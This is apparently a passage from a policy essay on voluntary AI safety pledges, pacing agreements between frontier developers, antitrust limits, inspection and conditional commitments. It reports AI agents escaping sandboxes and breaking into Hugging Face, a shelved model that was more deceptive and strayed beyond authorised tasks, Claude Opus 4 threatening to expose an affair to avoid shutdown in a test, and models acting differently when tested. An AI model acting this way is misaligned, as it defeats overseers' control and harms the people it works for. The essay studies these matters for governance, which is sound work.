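The pledge therefore seems to have failed because of what Anthropic expected from its rivals and from governments, while its fear of the technology changed little. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts this at middling levels of danger, where a firm will slow down with a rival but not alone. This also explains how the company could drop its pause promise in February and call for a joint slowdown in September.

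People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. The employee who led the drafting argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The same employee concedes that people could easily think the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. Mowshowitz replies that people relied on the promise, so abandoning it made future coordination harder between companies and with governments.

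The change seems to be a revision rather than a secret breach, since the text permitted it and Anthropic announced it openly. But a partner deciding whether to trust Anthropic's next promise will care about how the company behaves when a promise becomes hard to keep, and an escape clause does not reassure them about that.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made their restraint depend partly on what other developers do. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 contained a clause to this effect, and OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025.

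| Framework | Basic promise | How rivals could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to early 2026 | Pause if adequate safeguards are not ready | Anthropic might revise key commitments if others did not adopt similar ones |
| Anthropic, from February 2026 | Publish safety plans and risk reports, with outside review | It would not halt a dangerous model if a rival had released a comparable one |
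| OpenAI, April 2025 | Have sufficient safeguards before releasing a highly capable model | It might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Apply protections as models reach critical capabilities | Its adoption of the protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones |

OpenAI attached the most conditions to its clause. Before relaxing anything, it would confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's clause was looser. It applied if others had not adopted similar protections, even if no rival had released anything dangerous. Anthropic has kept its approach through several revisions. Its *Responsible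 Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) did.

The usual defence of these clauses is that one more dangerous model adds little harm once another is available. The strength of this defence depends on the cause of the harm. Suppose a model that can help terrorists build a weapon creates a 5% chance of an attack. A second model with the same abilities adds almost nothing to that risk, because the terrorists can already use the first. Suppose instead that each model has its own 5% chance of escaping human control. The second model then raises the total chance from 5% to almost 10%. A developer that mainly fears loss of control, as Anthropic appears to, therefore has less reason to relax its pledges when a rival has gone ahead.

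Such clauses weaken as the number of rivals grows. If a developer has five rivals, each with an independent 10% chance per year of releasing a dangerous model without good safeguards, the chance that at least one will do so in a given year is about 41%. The most reckless company can then lead all the others to loosen their standards.

But a clause that responds to rivals may still support cooperation, since pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on the threat of such a response. For company frameworks to work this way, rivals would have to see each other's conduct, agree on what counts as a violation, and have a way to resume cooperation after one. The arrangement would be more resilient if a developer promised to restore its safeguards once the rival restored its own than if it treated the rival's lapse as permanent permission to weaken them.

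### The September endorsements

Amodei's view of the danger had changed by September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls thinking in 2023 that a slowdown made little sense, because researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones of the time. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development around the summer and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that a similar group of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

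He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first proposal, and the other two required agreement from other developers or governments.

The heads of Anthropic's main rivals replied the same day, 12 September, but endorsed different things. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI, too, would admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The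 AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed the plan.

Musk's version would not pace development in the sense Amodei meant, because a company that keeps its best models private can still use them to build better ones, which is the process Amodei fears most. The endorsements made public that the leading developers were willing to discuss a slower pace, as the employees' statement had done in July for its signatories. The endorsements did not settle how much slower the pace should be, when the slowdown should start, or who would check that developers kept to it.

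Each chief executive also had commercial reasons to be careful. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI were both working towards stock market listings that could break records, though OpenAI had postponed its listing beyond 2026 while it worked on safety. Anthropic listed in November. A cynic could read the essay as marketing for that listing. OpenAI's delay is harder to dismiss, because postponing a sale of shares has a cost, unlike a public statement of support.

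### The White House Accord

Seventeen days after the essay, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Its four layers of control are monitoring, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. The monitoring must cover dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and companies must make sure their models do not hack into outside systems. The board committee must make sure the company fixes any problems.

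*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the accord as a step towards Amodei's proposal for evaluators. But the accord does not limit the pace of development, and Business Standard describes its aim as strengthening safeguards without slowing development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The lack of a limit on pace probably made it possible for Trump and Zuckerberg to sign alongside Amodei.

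The accord is voluntary, but Trump called it "morally binding". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes a passage in which the companies accept that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law over time.

Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that sign them, and allow the public to verify them. The accord suits its signatories better than the 2023 commitments did, since most of them train frontier models. It does less well on precision and public verification. Business Standard notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. The auditors report to each company's board, and the four layers include no promise to publish the auditors' findings.

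The accord originally had no dates either. The White House published deadlines on 3 December, after the companies had met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these deadlines.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
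| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The deadlines make it easier to notice if a company does nothing. But they are mostly for setting up the system, and Stan observes that none applies to the auditors' work. A company could hire an auditor in December and still have no audit a year later. In early December 2026 none of the deadlines had passed, so it was not yet known whether companies would meet even these.

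### Slower releases and slower development

Some conduct changed after September. OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in tests of alignment, meaning whether it reliably does what its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is good evidence of restraint, since OpenAI gave up a product it was about to sell.

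It did not lead to a long gap between releases. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. By 18 November Google had released four models in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) maintains that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. That may be true despite the quick releases, since nobody outside the company knows how quickly they would have come without those requirements.

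Anthropic then announced stronger measures. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its work on alignment. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

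Delaying releases and slowing development protect against different dangers. Holding back a finished model keeps it away from criminals and from users who would give it too much freedom. It protects much less against a model that escapes from its developer's own computers, as OpenAI's agents did, and not at all against AI that helps to build its successors. If a company holds back releases while research continues at full speed, the gap between its public and private models grows, and outsiders know less about the danger than before.

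| Announced measure | What it slows | How outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | The model does not appear |
| Anthropic pauses general releases | Release | No new advanced model appears |
| OpenAI pauses training after an escape | Development | Mostly by trusting OpenAI |
| Anthropic delays its next training run | Development | Mostly by trusting Anthropic |
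| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model in research | Development | Mostly by trusting Anthropic |

Fortune's *OpenAI says its AI agents escaped a secure 'sandbox' again* (2026) reports that the training pause in the table was OpenAI's second and followed another escape in September. A pause after an accident shows that a company will stop to repair a fault, as any careful manufacturer would. Anthropic's delay is more interesting because, by Amodei's account, no incident caused it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic would have given up half of a three-month lead.

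But the next model's delay could be shorter than six weeks, because engineers can prepare data, test methods and improve older models while they wait for the main training run. Only someone inside the company could tell how much of this work went on.

The 14-day wait is a small measure, but it could slow development more if AI shortened the time between models, which is when Amodei thinks slowing down is most necessary. If a company produces a new model every 100 days, adding 14 days to each cycle reduces its pace by about 12%. If AI shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same wait would reduce the pace by about 32%. These are upper limits, because other research would continue during the wait.

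In its roadmap of 19 October, Anthropic also promised a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Until then, its measures are separate decisions that it could reverse. No rival has publicly matched the training delay.

The companies have found it harder to fully keep their promise to admit evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes what Anthropic and OpenAI have done but finds that evaluators don't get all the access an employee has, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

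On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three rejected this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

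Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, including ones that would help someone steal or misuse a model. But employees and evaluators are often the only people who can notice when a company breaks a pledge about what it does internally. If they believe reporting a breach could end their careers, outsiders will hear of fewer breaches, whatever OpenAI's motives were in this case.

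### Antitrust law

US antitrust law makes it easier for developers to slow down separately than to agree to do so together. It forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, and a promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly looks like such an agreement.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying customers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed on 12 September to a slowdown, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. The suit also cites the employees' July statement as an early sign of coordination. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or, as AP describes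 it, to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

The companies' best defence may be that they never made an agreement. Rivals who reach the same decision separately do not break the law, even if each watches what the others do. Musk promised nothing in his three-word reply, and Altman committed OpenAI only to admitting evaluators. This defence weakens as the companies make their plans more definite, but vague endorsements are less useful as a pact.

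If a court did find an agreement, a good motive might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Court answered that competitors cannot justify such a restriction by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The plaintiffs in the AI case make nearly the same argument, that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. A standard only for safety tests would be easier to defend than a limit on progress, because customers might benefit from it directly.

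Amodei had foreseen the difficulty, and his essay asked the government to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety, without having to take part in them itself. According to ABC News, Altman thought that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before acting on safety. Their positions are compatible, since Altman was talking about what one company can do and Amodei about what several can do together.

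A waiver from the administration would help only in part. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can state that they do not intend to sue, but private plaintiffs still could, and they can recover three times their losses. Only a statute would provide secure protection. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring warns that even the regular meetings on safety standards that the accord requires may raise antitrust concerns.

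The legal risk can also change whether a pact holds. In the stag hunt described earlier, a developer paces if it is more than two-thirds confident that its partner will. If the threat of lawsuits reduces the value of pacing together from 3 to 2.5, the developer has to be more than 80% confident. Lawyers will also advise it to avoid the conversations that could give it that confidence.

This helps explain why most pledges are parallel promises to a government or the public. Each company can make one without negotiating with its rivals, but can also withdraw it without breaking a commitment to them.

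### Pledges that the law can enforce

A voluntary promise may still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often used this power when companies broke promises about privacy. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had misled users about their privacy and violated an earlier commission order. The commission might treat a false statement about AI safety the same way.

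The commission would have to show that the statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers and mattered to their choices. Vague promises to act responsibly would rarely meet this test. The commission could more easily act against a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor. It would find it hard to challenge Anthropic's change of policy in February, because the company announced the change openly and had reserved the right to make it. The law on deception is therefore better suited to punishing a secret breach than to stopping a company from openly changing its policy.

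Political ties make enforcement harder to predict. Andrew Ferguson, the commission's chairman, is also a vice-chair of the task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines with the companies. He might be unusually well informed about a breach, but he might also be less willing to pursue it because doing so could embarrass the administration.

State laws go further than voluntary pledges because a company cannot abandon its legal duties on its own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires published frameworks, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to GovAI, the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for both laws and for the European Union's AI Act. In this respect the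 early pledges had a lasting effect, even though Anthropic later abandoned the central promise of its own.

These laws let companies decide much of what their frameworks contain. A developer in California may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and explains any important change. The prospect of penalties also gives it a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy beside it. Its enforceable promises are therefore in a different document from its more ambitious ones. Mowshowitz sees the first document as written for the law and the second as "for real". A more charitable explanation is that a company will set more ambitious goals if it does not risk a fine for missing them.

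An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the accord's promise of outside auditors lasts until then, the law can replace it for the companies it covers.

Congress could strengthen these duties or remove them. Crowell & Moring note that the proposed FRONTIER Act contains many of the accord's principles, including outside evaluation. A federal law could also override state laws, as the technology industry and the White House have both sought. Amodei argued in his November essay that any federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. If Congress instead replaced the state laws with weaker rules, developers would again be free to abandon many of their safety promises when a rival pulled ahead.

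## Inspection, shared evidence and conditions agreed in advance

A developer or state that no longer shares its partners' fears may still keep to an arrangement if it expects them to notice a breach quickly. It may also stay if it and its partners trust the same evidence, or if they all agreed in advance what each would do if a particular event occurred. Each of these features helps much more with some disagreements than with others.

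### How quickly partners must notice a breach

The detection lag is how long it takes the other partners to learn that one has defected. Fudenberg and Koh work out how long this lag can be before pacing breaks down. In the version of their model with hidden capabilities, the rival also races once it learns of the defection, but the defector keeps the lead it has built.

Take the same numbers as before (α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate of 3, and safety research at half the speed of a racing firm), with a hazard rate λ that is the same everywhere above the safety threshold. A firm that paces forever gets 0.4. If the lag is L, a cheat gets

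(1 − x)/(1.5 + λ) + x/(2 + λ), where x = e^(−(1.5 + λ)L).

The first term is the cheat's profit while its rival still paces, and the second is its profit once both race. With no lag, x is 1 and the cheat earns only what it would in an open race. As the lag grows, x shrinks towards 0 and the cheat's payoff rises towards what it would earn by racing against a rival that never reacts. Pacing lasts as long as the payoff from cheating is no more than 0.4.

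| Perceived hazard rate | Longest lag that pacing survives | The same lag if one unit of time were a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Any | Any |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 222 days |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 72 days |
| 0.55 | 0.04 | 15 days |
| Below 0.5 | None | None |

The hazard is a rate, so a hazard of 0.9 means a 59% chance of disaster over one unit of time. The year is only an illustration, since the model's unit of time has no fixed length.

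A fall in perceived hazard from 0.9 to 0.7 cuts the tolerable lag by two-thirds, and a fall to 0.55 cuts it by more than nine-tenths. Inspections that were frequent enough when the partners signed may therefore be too infrequent after a few reassuring years. Partners who worry less will probably also want to spend less on inspection, even though the arrangement will then need more of it.

If the partners disagree, the detection lag has to be short enough for the one that worries less. A firm that believes the rate is 0.9 would keep the pact with inspections every few months, but if its rival believes it is 0.55, both need to detect breaches within about two weeks. If the rival's belief drops below 0.5, even instant detection will not keep it in the pact. Fast inspection makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because both firms racing from the start remains an equilibrium whatever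 the lag.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh instead ask how quickly a firm must learn that its rival has stopped. Stopping first is risky because the rival keeps racing until it learns of the stop, which reduces the first firm's profits and prolongs the danger. In the paper's example, which assumes a hazard rate of 1, both firms may race forever if the news takes more than 15 units of time on average. At a hazard rate of 0.6, the paper's formula lowers that limit to 7. Here too, firms that see less danger need to learn sooner that a rival has stopped. (The two papers use different numbers, so their units are not comparable.)

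When news travels fast enough, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each firm would still prefer to stop second, but it gains little by holding out briefly, so the extra development shrinks roughly in proportion as the average lag gets shorter.

Better monitoring can do harm, however, when partners barely trust each other. In one of the paper's examples, stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever, but each firm puts the chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop at only about 8%. If news of a rival's actions takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the firms can both stop on an agreed date, because waiting for proof would take too long. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, each firm prefers to race until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Below about 0.6 units, a firm can risk stopping first.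 A modest improvement in inspection could therefore destroy a pact that would be possible with either worse or much better inspection.

### What an evaluator inside a company would see

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer, could shorten or remove the lag. Their example is METR. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). The employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

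Such access matters because much of the evidence about a developer's pace stays inside the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February risk report relied on internal tests of how well AI can do AI research, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the models. A company could race for months without releasing anything, and an outsider who tested only its public models would not notice. Outsiders with internal access can also check whether safeguards work. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses.

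But the detection lag lasts until rivals learn what evaluators have found, and evaluators do not decide alone what to tell them. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or Anthropic's own practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need approval to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Developers do have some reason to limit what is disclosed, because a fact that shows how dangerous a model is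 may also show a competitor how to build one.

Publication is also slow. METR's reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report came out on 20 October and 5 November. A pact that needs detection within 15 days could not rely on reviews that take two or three months, though these reviews were never intended as alarms. An embedded evaluator could instead send the other partners a brief notice of whether a company had kept within an agreed limit, without technical details. This would protect trade secrets, but the partners would have to trust the evaluator's word.

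It is uncertain whether they should, because each company chooses who inspects it. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and already runs a joint business group with it. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody who has other significant business with a developer should do this job. METR faces milder pressure because, as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains, it depends on good working relationships with companies. It therefore let participants in the pilot it describes drop out silently, and it sometimes held back an unflattering claim.

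Letting a developer withdraw from evaluation without anyone being told is a serious flaw in a pact, even if it was sensible in a pilot. Evaluators' access is voluntary, so a developer that no longer worries about the risk can end it. If the evaluators must announce immediately that they have lost access, rival developers get an early warning. But rivals could continue pacing their own development for months without knowing that one company is no longer being monitored if the evaluators aren't allowed to tell them.

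### Detection or built-in limits

States would need other methods, because a government is unlikely to give a foreign rival's staff free access to its laboratories. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, judge that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to model weights and training processes. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that most technical verification methods still needed years of research, but that physical inspection could often take their place. Even without access to weights and training processes, inspectors could visit data centres, count the AI chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. They would then know where the chips were, but not what they were being used for.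 Scher and Thiergart also expected staff interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well.

Chips could eventually handle more of the verification and enforcement. Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement that use chips with built-in, tamper-resistant mechanisms. In a verification agreement, the chips provide proof of how their owners have used them, and a state that breaks the rules faces retaliation. In a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden computations, and their rules can change only when all members, or a large majority, have approved the change with a cryptographic signature.

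Suppose a newly elected government decides that its predecessor exaggerated the danger. Under a verification agreement, it can leave and use all its chips for forbidden purposes the same day. To do this after leaving a ruleset agreement, it would first have to produce chips without the built-in limits, which could give the other members advance warning. Built-in limits therefore protect better against a government that openly changes its mind.

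These limits protect less well against a secret breach than ordinary detection does. If one state's limits stopped working and its rivals' did not, that state could race while its rivals could not. With ordinary detection, the others can respond as soon as they find out. In Aarne and Petrie's main example, where winning is worth 1.5, staying in the agreement is worth 1 and a race has a 10% chance of disaster, cheating is worth 1.35 times the cheat's chance of winning. If quick detection keeps that chance at 55%, cheating is worth about 0.74, which is less than staying. If a one-sided failure of the limits raises it to 90%, cheating is worth about 1.2, and a partner would stay only if it put the chance of disaster above 26%.

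| | Verification agreement | Ruleset agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A member openly changes its mind | It can race at once | It needs new chips first |
| A member cheats in secret | The others can respond once they know | The others stay limited for a time |
| How the agreement could collapse | Everyone races at once on existing chips | One side races while the others cannot |

Either kind of agreement can therefore collapse suddenly. Members of a verification agreement still own large numbers of unrestricted chips, and when the agreement ends they can all start using the methods it prohibited. Prospective members of a ruleset agreement may refuse to join for fear of being the only ones still bound by it. Aarne and Petrie think a verification agreement would probably be more stable, because it makes a large lead harder to build.

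Built-in rules are also hard to change once members' beliefs diverge. If every major member must sign a change, the rules stay as they were when members last agreed, even if one now thinks them too weak and another thinks them too strict. Aarne and Petrie consider a mixture, in which chips block only especially dangerous kinds of training and members share verified test results for other powerful models. This would limit the deadlock to the cases on which members agreed most strongly at the start.

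After a small breach, the offender could win back some trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this may not be enough, because finding one secret data centre makes people suspect that there are others.

### Joint scientific assessment

Inspection shows partners what the others are doing, but not how dangerous it is. Governments have set up joint scientific bodies partly to assess that danger. Scientists from more than 30 countries contributed to the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition appeared in February. The United Nations General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Both assess evidence and leave policy to governments.

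Partners who accept the same finding and interpret it in the same way can still end up further apart in their estimates of the risk. Suppose government A puts the chance of disaster at 20% and government B puts it at 2%. A joint panel then reports a result that both consider three times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, A's estimate rises to 43% and B's to about 6%, so the gap between them grows from 18 to 37 percentage points.

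Yet this may help an arrangement. If B supports restraint whenever its estimate is above 5%, the finding has persuaded it to join. A scientific panel can therefore help cooperation without making beliefs converge, as long as it raises the estimate of the least worried essential partner above the level at which that partner considers restraint worthwhile. Equally, a reassuring report could take B back below 5% while A remained alarmed.

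Shared authorship also helps because a warning from a rival looks like a bargaining move, as the Chinese reaction to Amodei's essay showed. When asked about his claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security, China's foreign ministry said that spreading threat narratives would only disrupt global AI governance. The analyst Poe Zhao pointed out in an interview with The Indian Express that the ministry had responded to the framing but taken no position on pacing itself. The Chinese government would find it harder to dismiss the same warning as an American tactic if it had nominated some of the scientists.

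The record of other panels is mixed. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments must review their limits on ozone-damaging chemicals at least every four years, using assessments by expert panels, so the scientists' findings inform a decision that is already scheduled. Governments have accepted climate science even more formally, by approving the summaries of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports line by line. Yet their climate commitments still fall far short of what the problem requires. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this shortfall to disputes over responsibility, conflicting interests and the difficulty of winning support for expensive measures.

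The comparison suggests that the difficulty of cutting emissions, rather than agreement on the science, separated the two cases. A few companies made most of the ozone-damaging chemicals, and substitutes soon became available, whereas cutting carbon emissions affects nearly every industry. Governments can accept how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes and still disagree about who should stop emitting it.

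This is the main objection to relying on joint assessment for AI, and a strong one. The American and Chinese governments already name many of the same dangers but regulate them differently, and a better report would not settle how much a lead is worth or who should give one up. Shared findings may be enough for accident warnings, where neither side sacrifices much, but for pacing they are probably necessary in some form and far from sufficient.

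AI also moves faster than scientific reports. The February edition came out before Anthropic disclosed what Mythos could do and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the two events that changed official views most in 2026. Partners might learn more from a standing international team of scientists that could examine the records of a serious incident within days. METR and Redwood did something like this after the July break-in, but OpenAI invited them and no foreign government took part.

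### Agreeing on a test instead of a forecast

A conditional commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated event or test result occurs. The condition is often a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or its developer must stop. Amodei's proposal for evaluators includes such checkpoints, which would take effect when a model showed specified dangerous abilities.

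Suppose developer A thinks there is a 60% chance that within two years AI will be able to design its successors without human help, while developer B puts the chance at 5%. A pause would reduce each developer's payoff by 10. B will not pause now, because it thinks the danger is remote. But B may well promise to pause if that ability appears, since it expects the promise to reduce its payoff by only 0.5 on average. A then gets the protection it wants in the case it fears. They don't have to agree on a probability, and B's low estimate makes it more willing to promise.

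Agreeing on conditions in advance works best when partners disagree about what will happen. If B only underestimated the speed of progress, it will see its mistake when the new ability arrives. But B may also have thought that such an ability would be harmless. If so, it signed because it never expected to have to pause, and when the test comes out positive it faces the full loss of 10 for a pause it considers pointless.

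The adversarial collaboration between sceptics and worried forecasters suggests that doubters will often remain unconvinced, since learning the answer to even one of their best questions would barely have narrowed the gap between the two groups. Partners should therefore expect a doubting party to still have doubts when it has to act. Something else must make it keep its commitment, such as quick detection of a breach or a law already in force.

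Partners also have to choose what to measure. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to danger. A model's capabilities are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to establish and give partners more to argue about. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed rules that would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ basic calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The government would review these criteria at least once a year and eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on capabilities, because dangerous models will probably need less computing power over time.

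### A clause and a disputed result

A clause between two developers might read as follows.

> If a model leaves its sealed test environment in at least 3 of 20 trials of the agreed test, its developer will stop training more capable models within 48 hours. Either partner may then request 40 new trials. A second evaluator, drawn by lot from a list both partners have approved, will complete them within ten days. Training may resume only if the model leaves in fewer than 6 of the new trials, or if improved safeguards later meet the same standard.

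Nobody who signs this agreement has to say how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose the first evaluator counts 4 escapes in 20 trials, and the developer objects that the test was artificial because the testers had removed every harmless way to finish the task.

Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes almost the same argument between researchers and officials in 2025. Anthropic's researchers had let models read the emails of a fictional man who planned to shut the AI down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, replied that anyone can steer a model towards a result that makes headlines. Britain's AI Security Institute also criticised many such tests for lacking hypotheses and control conditions. Defenders answered that the tests show what a model can do in particular circumstances, even if they do not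 prove it would do so in ordinary use. More trials would not have settled the argument, because the two sides disagreed about what the test measured.

Under the clause, the developer can't prevent the stop by objecting now, because it approved the test before anyone knew the result. It can only ask for the second round. Suppose the model escapes in 5 of those 40 trials. Training resumes, and the worried partner complains that the combined total of 9 escapes in 60 trials is 15%, the same rate as the 3 in 20 that requires a stop. The developer has lost up to ten days to what it considers a false alarm. Both complaints are reasonable, but the partners have reached a decision without either having to change its mind about the danger.

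Chance will produce some wrong decisions even when nobody cheats. A model with a long-run escape rate of 10% would trigger the first stop about 32% of the time, and one with a rate of 25% would do so about 91% of the time. A model at exactly 15% would fail the second round 57% of the time. More trials would reduce these errors but take longer. The partners have to decide beforehand whether they would rather stop a safe model by mistake or continue with a dangerous one, and they will disagree about this too because they view the risk differently.

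The wording also leaves unclear whether an agent has left the test environment if it stays inside but sends instructions to a computer outside. Nor does it specify who decides whether the next model is "more capable", when that model might be better at programming and worse at biology. An arbitrator could answer such questions, provided that the partners name one before a dispute arises.

### How conditions fail

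Because a threshold in Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy was vague, people could not agree on how dangerous particular models were. Better drafting solves only part of this problem, because the science of testing is weak. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make sure that results mean much outside the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel of Stanford University adds that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents. Tests may therefore be least reliable for the kind of system that has caused the most alarm, since the July break-in involved hundreds of agents working together.

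If a developer may train only when its models meet a precise test threshold, it has a reason to improve their scores whether or not the models become safer in use. The models' behaviour may also mislead evaluators, since The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes research in which leading models could often tell a test from real use.

The evaluator could keep the test secret, but then the developer could not approve it beforehand and could object to it after the result. As a compromise, the partners could approve the method and some sample trials, and the evaluator could draw the real trials from a larger hidden set. The developer could still claim that the hidden trials were unlike the samples, but an arbitrator could check this.

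Conditions agreed in advance are hardest to keep when a model reaches the threshold, because one partner, probably the leader, then knows that it has to stop while the other catches up. It will be tempted to argue that the threshold was too low. The closest real case is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause, although that was a general revision of its policy and not a response to one test result.

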